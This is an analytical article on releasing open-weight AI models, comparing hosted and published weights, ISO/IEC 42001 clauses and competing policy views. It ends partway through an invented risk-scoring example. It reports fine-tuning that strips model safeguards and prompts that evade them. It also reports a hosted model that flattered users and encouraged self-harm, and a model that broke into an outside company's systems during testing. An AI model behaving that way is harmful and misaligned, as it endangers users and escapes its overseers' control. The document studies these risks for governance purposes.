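# Open-weight model release and the limits of AI management standards

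## What publishing model weights changes, and what an AI management standard asks

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, known as weights, anyone can download. OpenAI, IBM, Alibaba and many smaller developers have published such models, which people run on their own computers, adapt and pass on. Standards bodies have meanwhile written rules for how an organisation should manage its AI work. The best known set, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023, and an organisation can pay an outside auditor to certify that it conforms. The standard suits an organisation that continues to monitor its systems, change them, correct faults and eventually retire them. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its ability to do those things, because it no longer holds the only copy.

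### Weights, copies and derivatives

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out more or less random, and training repeatedly adjusts them slightly until the arithmetic turns a piece of text into a sensible continuation of it. The weights hold what the model has learned, including the tendency to refuse certain requests, so anyone who has the files has the model.

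Releasing a model's weights means putting its weight files on a public site, often Hugging Face, a large repository for AI models. People who download them can then run the model with no connection to the developer. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that the largest models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run and adapt. They conclude that the risk of misuse for those models lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

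People often call such models "open source", though most releases leave out the training data and the training code. Tse and colleagues treat openness as a spectrum that depends on which components a developer shares and under what licence. The weights are the component that matters for control, so "open-weight model" here means any model whose weights are public, whatever else the developer releases.

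Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes, or a university might improve its performance in a language that the developer neglected. The result is a new set of weights, called a derivative, which its maker can also publish. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also weaken safeguards by accident.

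### Five powers, before and after release

Instead of publishing a model's weights, a developer can host the model. The weights then stay on servers the developer controls, and users reach the model only through the developer's website, app or programming interface (API). Because every request passes through those servers, the developer has five powers that a weight release weakens or ends.

| Power | Hosted model | Published weights |
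|---|---|---|
| Seeing use | The developer can log requests and look for patterns of abuse | Copies run on other people's machines and report nothing back |
| Filtering use | Filters check what goes into the model and what comes out | The developer can supply a filter, and the user can leave it off |
| Updating the model | One change reaches every user | A fix is another download, and old copies go on working |
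| Cutting off a user | The developer can check identities and close accounts | There is no account to close, and a licence term is hard to enforce against an unknown user |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer can take it offline or restore an earlier version | The developer can delete its own page, but the copies remain |

IBM, which publishes the Granite family of language models, illustrates the contrast on filtering. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, describe Granite Guardian, a companion set of open models that detects risky prompts and responses. A bank running Granite may well want to use Guardian, but someone with bad intentions won't install it.

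Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to compare how hosted and open-weight models can be updated or withdrawn. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI has published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch. Tse and colleagues note that such a fix works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

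Control over a hosted model is still incomplete. Users find prompts that get around the safeguards of both hosted and open-weight models, and some fine-tuning attacks succeed through the fine-tuning services that hosting companies sell. Tse and colleagues add that even a company with full logs has only a limited view of what its customers finally do with the output. A developer can also publish a model's weights while running a paid service on the same model. It then keeps all five powers over its own service, but a user it cuts off can continue with a downloaded copy.

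A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot undo the release. If a company hosts a model for six months and learns nothing alarming, it can still publish the weights, having delayed release by six months. If it publishes on the first day and learns something alarming in the sixth month, it can do little more than warn people. The exposure lasts as long as copies exist, so publishing also exposes the model to methods of misuse that nobody has invented yet. Deleting the official page doesn't remove existing copies, though Casper and colleagues accept that ending the supply can make a model much less accessible.

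People also value open weights partly because they are permanent. A clinic that runs a model on its own premises can keep patient data there, and no supplier can withdraw the model. Researchers can repeat one another's experiments on the same weights and study a model's internals in ways that an API does not allow. Tse and colleagues list these benefits at length, and cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that they may outweigh the added risk. Irreversibility doesn't settle whether to publish, but it makes what the developer knows and decides beforehand matter most. A management standard is one place to look for rules about that.

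### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish ISO/IEC 42001, whose first edition is dated 18 December 2023 (IEC, 2023). It is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not for how safe a given product must be. The standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001) are also management system standards and have the same clause structure. India has adopted the text without deviations as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), which keeps the international clause numbers.

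An organisation that claims conformity must meet all the requirements, which are in clauses 4 to 10. Clause 4 requires it to determine what its AI systems are for, who has a stake in them, and what its management system covers. Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Under clause 6, the organisation sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and defines how it will assess risks, treat them and judge its systems' effects on individuals and societies. None of the seven clauses sets a maximum level of risk. Clause 7 covers resources, competence, communication and records. Under clause 8 the organisation carries out its plans, and under clause 9 it measures the results, audits itself and reports the findings to top management. Clause 10 requires it to correct failures to meet requirements and to keep improving.

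Annex A follows the clauses and lists 38 controls in nine groups. A control is a measure that keeps a risk in check or changes it, and these cover matters such as data quality, testing, deployment, event logs, information for users and dealings with suppliers. Under the annex's opening paragraph, an organisation need not use every control and may design its own, even though the annex is headed "normative" and each control uses the word "shall".

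Under the standard, an organisation starts from its risk assessment, chooses how to treat each risk and identifies the controls those treatments need. It then compares its selection with Annex A to check that it has missed nothing necessary, and adds any necessary controls that the annex lacks. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. The organisation may exclude a control because the risk assessment did not find it necessary or because no outside rule demands it. A developer that publishes weights and hosts nothing might exclude the control on event logs because it operates no system to log. The standard requires the comparison and the written reason. Outsiders may never read that reason, since the organisation has to show its controls to interested parties only "as appropriate".

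Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control. Although it is also headed "normative", it is even less strict. An organisation may alter or replace the guidance, and does not have to justify in its statement of applicability which parts it followed.

Clause 4.1 requires an organisation to determine its role, which can also affect how far the requirements and controls apply to it. Schellman's *Understanding Your AI Role in ISO 42001 Certification* (2024), a guide from a firm that audits against the standard, explains the main roles. Producers design, build or train AI, and Schellman's examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. Providers offer products, services or platforms that use AI, while customers use AI that others supply. Partners, such as a company selling training data, support a system without full control over it. One organisation can hold several roles at once. A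 company that trains a model and publishes the weights is a producer, and also a provider if it sells access to a hosted version. A start-up that downloads those weights, fine-tunes them and sells a chatbot is a user of the first company's model, the producer of a derivative and a provider to its own clients.

The organisation also sets the scope of its management system. Clause 4.3 requires it to consider its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties when doing so, but names no activity that must be included. Under the standard's definitions, "the organization" can be just one part of a larger company, and "top management" is then whoever directs that part. Manimbo (2026), the head of Schellman's ISO practice, writes in *Understanding ISO 42001* that organisations can scope their certification "as they see fit". In Schellman's experience, they usually scope it to customer-facing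 services, because customers ask for the certificate. A developer could therefore certify its paid API and leave the publication of weights out of scope.

### What a certificate attests

ISO writes the standard but does not certify organizations against it. Independent certification bodies do the audits, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs the auditing of management systems in general, and ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) adds requirements specific to AI. Certification runs in three-year cycles, with a full audit in the first year and lighter surveillance reviews in the next two.

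ANAB, the American accreditation body, says in *ISO/IEC 17021-1* that a certificate gives assurance that an organisation has implemented a management system in line with its own policy and the relevant standard. Product certification is a separate activity, in which a certifier verifies that a product meets specified requirements. The International Accreditation Forum and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, which covers the older quality standard, warns that a certificate does not mean that the product itself is certified. It also expects a certified company to consistently supply products that meet customer and legal requirements, so a certificate is some indirect evidence about products. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can fairly be read in the same way. Manimbo writes that the standard "does not regulate AI outputs".

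Developers with opposite release policies hold the same certificate. Anthropic (2025), which offers its Claude models as hosted services, announced certification of its AI management system in January of that year. IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models, which it releases under a permissive licence and which have been downloaded more than 30 million times. According to Gauthier and Leist, who work for IBM, certification took under three months and the auditor, Schellman, found no nonconformities. This result is evidence that IBM runs an orderly process around Granite, but it doesn't establish that any particular Granite release was safe to make or that models others later derive from Granite will be safe.

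A certificate's exact scope matters more than the announcement that it was granted. *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (Manimbo and Sigman, 2026) explains that a certificate has an explicit scope, which states the organisation's role and names the AI systems covered. Announcements tend to be vaguer. When a Chinese certifier granted Alibaba Cloud a certificate in August 2024, the announcement (CQC, 2024) described the standard and quoted an executive on AI services for customers, but it did not mention the Qwen models whose weights Alibaba publishes. Readers therefore can't tell from the announcement whether the certificate covers those models.

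American organisations often use the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) alongside the ISO standard or instead of it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the framework in January 2023. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as "intended for voluntary use", and NIST issues no certificates against it. The framework has four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and applies across the other three. Map establishes what a system is for and whom it could affect, Measure tests and tracks the risks, and Manage prioritises and responds to them. NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024 and is now revising the whole framework. The framework overlaps heavily with the ISO standard. A NIST table matches the framework's outcomes, item by item, to clauses and controls in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For example,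 it matches the item on setting risk tolerances to the clause on risk criteria.

Both documents address an organisation's own processes, which include training a model and preparing its weights for publication. Once the weights are uploaded, people whom the organisation does not direct and mostly cannot identify also have the model. What does the standard require of an organisation when it releases a model beyond the processes the standard governs?

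## Four views on who should decide a weight release, and how

Almost everyone who writes about open weights accepts that a release is permanent and that open models do a lot of good. They disagree about who should decide whether to release a particular model, and what that person or group must establish first. Some think a developer's ordinary AI management system can handle the decision. Some developers want a separate approval with stricter limits. Many open-source advocates would divide the responsibility among everyone who hosts, adapts or deploys a model, and would block a release only if it added serious danger beyond what is already available. Others think the developer shouldn't have the final word. People who hold one of these views often borrow from the others.

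The debate intensified in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models. Some US officials considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and dozens of other companies signed an open letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign.

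### What openness is good for

A company that hosts a model decides for all its users what the model will refuse to do, while anyone who has the weights can decide differently. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, count this as a benefit because people increasingly get information and communicate through such models, much as they do through social media. They also expect more competition, because a start-up that builds on published weights avoids the expense of training. They estimate that the computing time to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early-2024 prices. Open weights also help research, because some social scientists simulate how people behave, including their toxic speech, and most hosted models would suppress that output.

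Developers use the freedom to adapt open models. By August 2025 they had shared over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*. Tse and colleagues add that open models benefit security because defenders can run them on their own machines to look for vulnerabilities and respond to attacks, without depending on a few suppliers.

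Some of these benefits have limits. Kapoor and colleagues point out that outsiders can't trace the source of a bias from the weights without the training data, and that open models will do little to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing. They hope that customised models will vary more in their behaviour, so that one fault does not affect every product at once. Tse and colleagues worry instead that a flaw in a popular open model will spread to everything built on it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, found few studies of open-weight models specifically and had to infer the models' economic value from research on open science and open-source software.

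### Leaving it to the management system

Few people openly argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is enough for a weight release, so the case for it is best presented as a reading of the standard's text. The requirements are the same for every kind of AI and every method of delivery, but scrutiny can rise with the stakes because each organisation assesses risks against its own criteria. A small model that transcribes meetings might need a few pages of assessment, while a model that can write working cyberattacks would need far more. The required impact assessment covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and the removal of safeguards is foreseeable because people have already done it to thousands of open models. On this reading, an organisation that follows the clauses honestly will confront the dangers of a release without a special rule. A general standard also goes out of date more slowly than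 a rule written for one year's models.

IBM comes closest to arguing the case in public. Gauthier and Leist write that for developers the standard represents "an expectation of what responsible AI looks like in practice". They quote the chief executive of Schellman, IBM's auditor, who calls the Granite certificate a precedent for how transparency, accountability and innovation can coexist. They also describe work that IBM does before releasing a model, which a developer can do even if it gives up control afterwards. IBM tracks the origin and licences of more than 2.7 petabytes of training data, stress-tests the models and signs them digitally so that users can check the files are genuine.

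IBM has nevertheless written more specific guidance. *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework*, by Le Hors and Leist, sets minimum requirements for open-source AI projects according to their maturity and risk. IBM drew these from the practices behind its certified management system. Le Hors and Leist say that the open-source AI community "needs a common set of norms". They offer the baseline as an extension of the certified system and don't criticise the ISO standard. Still, IBM would have had little reason to write it if it thought the standard gave open-source developers all the guidance they needed.

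The weak point in this reading is the phrase "its own criteria", because a careless developer can set loose criteria and meet them. The reading shows that a careful developer can use the management system to reach a good decision about release, but whether any clause of the standard requires one depends on the exact wording.

### A separate approval with stricter limits

Tse and colleagues based their November 2026 framework on a general risk framework that Concordia AI had written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They looked in the general framework for measures that work only while the developer keeps control, and found many. It relied on identity checks for users, filters on an API and oversight of where customers deploy a model, and publishing the weights ends all three. This is the best argument against leaving a release to general rules, because a competent general framework failed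 at identifiable points. ISO/IEC 42001 may not fail in the same places, but the finding is a reason to check.

Their case for stricter limits begins with hosted models, which a company can judge with safeguards switched on because that is how users will meet them. A published model has to be judged by the most that a skilled and well-funded team could get out of it through fine-tuning. That team can then publish a version without the safeguards, which people with no skill can download. The developer cannot choose which of these groups gets access to the weights, so a capability that is tolerable behind an API may be too dangerous to release publicly.

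The limit also depends on how well society can absorb the harm. The same model might be too dangerous this year and acceptable later, once companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders properly. Tse and colleagues would apply the full procedure only to models near the frontier and ask much less of the rest. For a model of moderate risk, they think it is often useful to ask which form of access to offer, since a developer can admit vetted researchers or open access in stages.

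Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that publishes the weights of its Inkling models, reached a similar position four months earlier. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that a safe release depends on both the model and how ready the world is for it. The company's example is cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. Defenders with such a model could patch their systems before an attack, but attackers could use it to exploit the many systems still unpatched. Thinking Machines Lab therefore proposes to widen access in steps, choosing each time "the most open option the evidence supports". It can release a withheld model later if defences improve. The company concedes that this is difficult because defenders learn by working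 with capable models, and each step that gives more defenders access may also give it to attackers.

People who write guidance on standards also support a separate approval. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers offer hosted or restricted access first, and publish the weights only after enough time has passed without substantial harm and they have sufficient confidence in their risk management. The profile attaches this advice to Manage 2.4, the item of the NIST framework that deals with deactivating systems that go wrong. This placement makes sense because a developer that cannot deactivate a model after release has to do the equivalent work beforehand. Bengio and colleagues (2026) likewise say in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers should evaluate the risks before releasing open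 weights, and that they need tests beyond those for closed models because bad actors can fine-tune the safeguards away.

### Responsibility for those who have control

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, places himself "firmly in the open-weights camp". In his July essay *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) objects that people often argue as if the release were the only decision that counts. In his view, someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, while the Drupal project is responsible for what it controls, such as keeping a reported security flaw private until a fix is ready.

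He divides AI in the same way. The developer controls training, testing, documentation and the release. A repository such as Hugging Face decides which checks to run on uploaded files. The company that builds a product decides what data and tools the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval. A model may write a command that deletes a database, but the command can run only if the permissions other people set allow it. Buytaert wants governments to regulate each of these points, much as they set safety standards for cars, test drivers and license bars. He once favoured something like drug approval for software, but gave that up because regulators approve a drug for particular uses, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for that.

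*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) sets out a more detailed division, assigning 15 safety measures to the parties best placed to carry them out. The report followed a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held with GitHub in April 2024. For example, several parties can reduce the harm from sexual images made of people without their consent, though none stops it alone. The developer can screen its training data, and both the developer and those who adapt the model can add filters. Hosting services can remove models tailored to make such images, app builders can detect the images and let people report them, and social media platforms can limit their spread.

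Srikumar and colleagues also warn that this may fail because the parties have different incentives and often don't know what the others have done, so responsibility can end up "falling through the cracks". They separate reckless use, by people who are careless or badly informed, from deliberate misuse. Good documentation and sensible product rules can reduce recklessness. But someone who removes the safeguards and runs the model at home has most of the control and will ignore any duty that comes with it, so society has to rely on other defences, such as security in biology laboratories. Srikumar and colleagues still leave the release decision with the developer. They want developers to find out which results should make them pause, and in 2024 they found that nobody had yet set thresholds that would weigh against an open release.

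### Judging a release by what it adds

People who hold this view usually judge the release itself by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. The best-known version of this approach comes from Kapoor and colleagues. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. Next, the analyst gathers evidence of what open models add, assesses how easily new defences could meet the added danger, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be right. Such a study doesn't establish, on its own, that open models increase the danger.

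The method doesn't always favour release. When Kapoor and colleagues tried it on two cases, they judged the added risk to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities but considerable for sexual images of real people, because open models could be fine-tuned on one person's face and then used by anyone. The cybersecurity result dates from February 2024 and assumed no dramatic change in the balance between attack and defence. Given what Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview, the analysis needs to be repeated before anyone applies that result to the models of 2026.

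Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who used to lead public policy at Stability AI, turns the argument into a rule for governments. He would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when confident evidence shows an unacceptable risk that less drastic measures can't reduce. Such measures include banks blocking suspicious payments and fertiliser vendors controlling what they sell. He warns that businesses and public agencies will otherwise have to rent their most important tools from a handful of companies. His claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages dates from August 2025 and is now hard to rely on, but his default doesn't depend on it. If necessary, he says, governments could require outside evaluation before a frontier release and a documented decision that accounts for foreseeable risks. That is close to the separate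 approval that Tse and colleagues want.

Buytaert sets a higher bar for blocking a release. He argues that a government should have clear evidence that releasing the weights would make catastrophic harm much easier, and that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving the supply to another country. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed that line, but he thought this was "just a matter of time".

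Bengio and colleagues warn that if each release is compared only with what is already out, every new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass, so the total danger can keep growing. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method also has no way to weigh added risk against added benefit and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of. They say it is not a complete framework for making release decisions.

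### A decision the developer doesn't take alone

Özcan and colleagues start from the lack of any shared rule. In 2025 Anthropic treated its hosted model Claude Opus 4 as potentially posing a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek had meanwhile published an open-weight update of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the comparison doesn't prove that the update was as dangerous. But it shows that one company's caution can do little to reduce the risk if another publishes a similar model.

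The same three researchers continue this argument in an opinion article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, using OpenAI's gpt-oss as an example. OpenAI delayed that release for extra tests, fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become, and concluded that it added no substantial danger. The researchers find this sensible but note that OpenAI used its own framework and had no external oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluation. The researchers want common standards that set stricter release conditions for more capable models. Özcan and colleagues write that these would ideally take the form of ISO certification, but that ISO works too slowly, so government AI safety institutes should develop thresholds and tests in the meantime. The standard they have in mind would define when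 a model is safe enough to open, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not do.

Others want the government to take part directly. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the American review of new models should include open ones, which it apparently leaves out. MacCarthy opposes a general ban, but he argues that publishing weights is a business decision that shouldn't excuse a company from reducing a model's risks. Meta's hosted Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt version 1.2 from the testing that applies to version 1.1.

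Some critics say that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, and that this is no reason to leave them out. His reply is only partly convincing, since a review of the intact model would reveal little about the stripped versions that bad actors use. A reviewer would have to test those as well, as Tse and colleagues propose. Other critics say that no government can ban a model once its weights are public. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and that American law can reach both. A ban would make a dangerous model harder to find but would not eliminate it, so he also looks to cooperation with China and other countries.

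The main worry about this approach is that it could benefit the largest companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that closer scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, with safety rules that protect those companies from competitors. Buytaert makes a similar point about rules that only the biggest laboratories can afford to follow. Many signers of the July letter, however, have a commercial interest in open models, since they sell chips and services to people who use them.

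In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has never advocated a ban on open weights, though critics have often counted him among those who want one. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop misuse, because the likely misusers are not legitimate American businesses. But he thinks open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones, since developers can hardly monitor them and can't withdraw them. He also doubts the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a biological weapon, while a defence would take years.

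Amodei would require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and would use the results to judge whether open models are more dangerous. That puts him closest to the people who don't want developers to decide alone. In his statement, he doesn't say who would decide what happens when a model fails the tests.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts that people can check. One is whether ISO/IEC 42001 already requires a developer to assess the danger and record a decision before it publishes weights. If it does, a separate approval mainly adds stricter limits, but if it doesn't, a certified developer can publish without ever having considered whether it should. The importance of a separate approval also depends on what the developer can still do after publishing.

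Buytaert's division of responsibility depends on hosts, adapters and product builders accepting their share. A standard that binds only the certified organisation may not cover them. Bengio and colleagues say it is still unclear who should answer for harm from a modified model.

The marginal-risk argument depends on measurements made before the weights are released. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Brooks takes such uncertainty as a reason to permit release, while Özcan and colleagues warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Better tests would narrow this disagreement, but until they exist, the release decision depends heavily on which side has to prove its case.

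A developer that writes its own approval procedure can rewrite it, or grant itself an exception when a competitor publishes first. The case for outside authority is strongest if developers do this, and much weaker if their own rules have stopped them from releasing models they wanted to release.

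## Whether any clause requires a risk decision before release

ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention publishing a model's weights. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the word "release" appears only in the guidance in Annex B. Any duty to make a risk decision before release must therefore come from general clauses, which the developer applies to its own case.

Several clauses come close to requiring a risk decision before release. On a fair reading, a certified developer must assess the risks before it publishes a model that its management system covers, and a manager must accept whatever risk remains. But no mandatory clause requires anyone to decide whether to release the model. The only rule that could hold back a release is an optional control in Annex A, and the developer chooses what it checks.

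### From risk criteria to deployment

Clause 6.1.1 requires an organisation to establish risk criteria, its own rules for telling acceptable from unacceptable risk. The organisation must then determine its risks according to a system's field and intended use and the organisation's own circumstances, but the clause doesn't list misuse among these factors. A note also lets an organisation consider its systems in groups, so a developer might cover a whole family of models at once, even if it hosts some and publishes others.

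Clause 6.1.2 requires the organisation to define a process for assessing risks. The process has to identify risks that help or hinder the organisation's AI objectives, and estimate their consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies and, where applicable, a realistic likelihood. The organisation then compares the results with its criteria and ranks the risks for treatment. Repeated assessments have to give "consistent, valid and comparable results", so a developer that used one method to assess a model it hosted shouldn't switch to a more lenient one when it wants to publish the model.

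Clause 6.1.3 contains the only risk approval that the mandatory clauses require. Once the organisation has chosen its treatments and controls, "the designated management" must approve the treatment plan and the acceptance of residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. The organisation decides who these managers are, so they could be the board or the product manager who wants to launch. The clause sets no deadline for the approval and doesn't require the residual risk to fall within the criteria. Top management must also review the management system at planned intervals, but the list of matters for that review doesn't include individual releases.

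The impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 covers the misuse that clause 6.1.1 leaves out. The organisation must determine how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals and societies, and consider the results in its risk assessment. Annex B adds that an organisation should analyse how people could misuse its systems, and gives election misinformation as an example. The impact assessment must also consider the specific technical and social setting in which the system is deployed. Published weights have no specific setting, because people can run them anywhere. A developer would have to choose a range of plausible settings, including bad ones, and the clause gives no guidance on choosing them.

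Clause 8.2 requires an organisation to carry out risk assessments at planned intervals "or when significant changes are proposed or occur". Clause 8.4, on impact assessments, mentions only proposed changes, so that assessment should come before the change. A developer could argue that the word "or" lets it rely on a yearly review and ignore changes between reviews. An auditor would probably reject this, since the second half of the sentence would then have no effect, but using "and" instead of "or" would have removed the ambiguity.

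Two Annex A controls cover the last steps before a system goes into use. A developer that adopts A.6.2.4 must define and document how it will verify and validate the system, which roughly means checking that it meets its specification and suits its purpose. Under A.6.2.5, the developer must write a deployment plan and make sure that the system meets "appropriate requirements" before deployment. Outside its guidance, the standard sets no other condition that must be met before deployment.

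The guidance for these controls describes something very like a release gate, meaning a required approval, based on stated evidence, before weights are published. On development processes, it suggests that an organisation consider its release criteria, the approvals it needs at each stage and when it will assess impacts. On deployment, it says that an organisation should have requirements for a system to meet before "release and deployment", which can include tests, performance targets and management sign-offs. But an organisation may replace any of this guidance without explaining why. If a system can't meet its evaluation criteria, the guidance says that the organisation should "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", which can include reconsidering the performance requirement itself, but it doesn't mention withholding the system.

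### The case that the clauses add up to a decision

Suppose a certified developer hosts a model within the scope of its certificate and wants to publish the weights. Publishing changes who can use the model, which safeguards apply and whether the developer can take it back, so it is a significant change by any ordinary meaning. The guidance on impact assessment supports this, because it lists a significant change in the context of use as a possible reason for a new assessment. The change is "proposed" as soon as someone at the company suggests it, so Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 apply before the upload.

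The new impact assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse, which must include fine-tuning that removes the model's refusals. The developer includes the results in its risk assessment, scores them by a method comparable with the earlier one, and compares the score with its criteria. If the assessment identifies new risks that need treatment, clause 8.3 requires the developer to treat them through the process in clause 6.1.3. The designated managers must then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. They can hardly accept the risk of publishing a model without deciding, in effect, that they are willing to publish it. If the developer has also adopted A.6.2.5, it has to meet its deployment requirements before release, so the managers must give their approval by then if the deployment plan lists it as a requirement.

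An auditor could use this argument against a developer that uploaded a model with no new assessment or approval, and the developer would have little to say in reply. A defender of the standard could add that the loose wording is deliberate. According to its introduction, the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and leaves organisations to combine other frameworks with their own experience. Since the same clauses cover every kind of AI, a list of events that trigger a decision would never be complete.

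At four points, however, the argument works only if the developer cooperates.

### Where a developer can avoid the decision

The most complete way to avoid a required risk decision is to leave release out of the management system's scope, because the clauses apply only within it. If a company certifies its paid API and excludes publication, as clause 4.3 allows, clause 8.2 does not cover uploading the weights on any reading. The organisation must document its scope, so a customer can at least ask whether it includes publication. A legal duty to assess releases might make the omission awkward, but clause 4.2 would still leave the organisation to determine which outside requirements it addresses through the management system.

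The developer also sets its own risk criteria, though an auditor can check that they distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risk, as clause 6.1.1 requires. On a scale from 1 to 25, a limit of 25 would fail this check because it would accept every risk. A limit of 20 is much harder to challenge. Many organisations calculate the score by multiplying two ratings from 1 to 5, which cannot give a result between 20 and 25. A limit of 20 would then reject only the worst possible score, but the developer could truthfully say that it had a limit.

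The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, and ties the assessment to the organisation's own objectives. A developer whose main objective is wide adoption could therefore enter a delayed release in its register as a risk. It must still assess the consequences for individuals and societies, not only its own commercial losses, but the standard gives no rule for weighing one against the other.

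Excluding A.6.2.5 would be conspicuous. A developer that publishes models for a living would have to justify, in its statement of applicability, having no check before deployment. It could more easily adopt the control and choose undemanding requirements. Its plan might require that the files load correctly, a licence accompanies them and the documentation is complete. An auditor who found this inadequate would have to show from the developer's own risk assessment that more was necessary.

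The developer must also judge whether publication is a "deployment" or a "significant change", neither of which is among the standard's own 26 definitions. A developer could argue that uploading a file deploys nothing, because the people who download it put it to use. That argument is hard to sustain because the guidance on A.6.2.5 notes that an organisation can deploy a model separately from its software. However, the phrase "release and deployment" can be read to mean that the two are different, and the control itself mentions only deployment. A developer might also argue that weights are not an AI system at all, since Annex B gives "models" as an example of the tooling resources that go into one.

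"Significant change" is looser still. Publishing a hosted model's weights removes controlled distribution, which was one of the safeguards, but if the files are identical, a developer could say that only the distribution has changed. If a developer publishes a new model without hosting it first, there is no earlier system to change, and neither 8.2 nor 8.4 lists a new system as a reason for an assessment. A sensible auditor would treat a new model as a significant change in what the organisation provides, and clause 6.1.4 covers deployment in any case. But the developer makes the judgement first, and no clause specifically requires it to record why it considered a change insignificant.

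Scope and criteria are the more serious gaps, because an auditor will find no fault with a developer that uses them skilfully. If the developer instead excludes the deployment control, or denies that publishing is a change, it has to defend a weak argument if anyone asks.

### An invented example

In this made-up example, a certified developer hosts a language model. It scores each risk by multiplying a likelihood from 1 to 5 by a severity from 1 to 5, and its criteria allow it to accept scores up to 9. One risk in its register is that criminals of modest skill could use the model to write ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. The company rates the severity at 4, because an attack could close a hospital for days. It rates the likelihood at 2, because its filters catch most such requests and it closes the accounts of people who persist. The score is 8, so the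 company accepts the risk.

Some customers want to run the model on their own machines, so the sales team proposes publishing the weights. The risk team scores the same entry again, first switching off the filters, then fine-tuning a copy of the model to stop refusing requests, and finally training that copy further on working attack code.

| State of the model | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Limit of 9 |
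|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with filters and account checks | 2 | 4 | 8 | Within |
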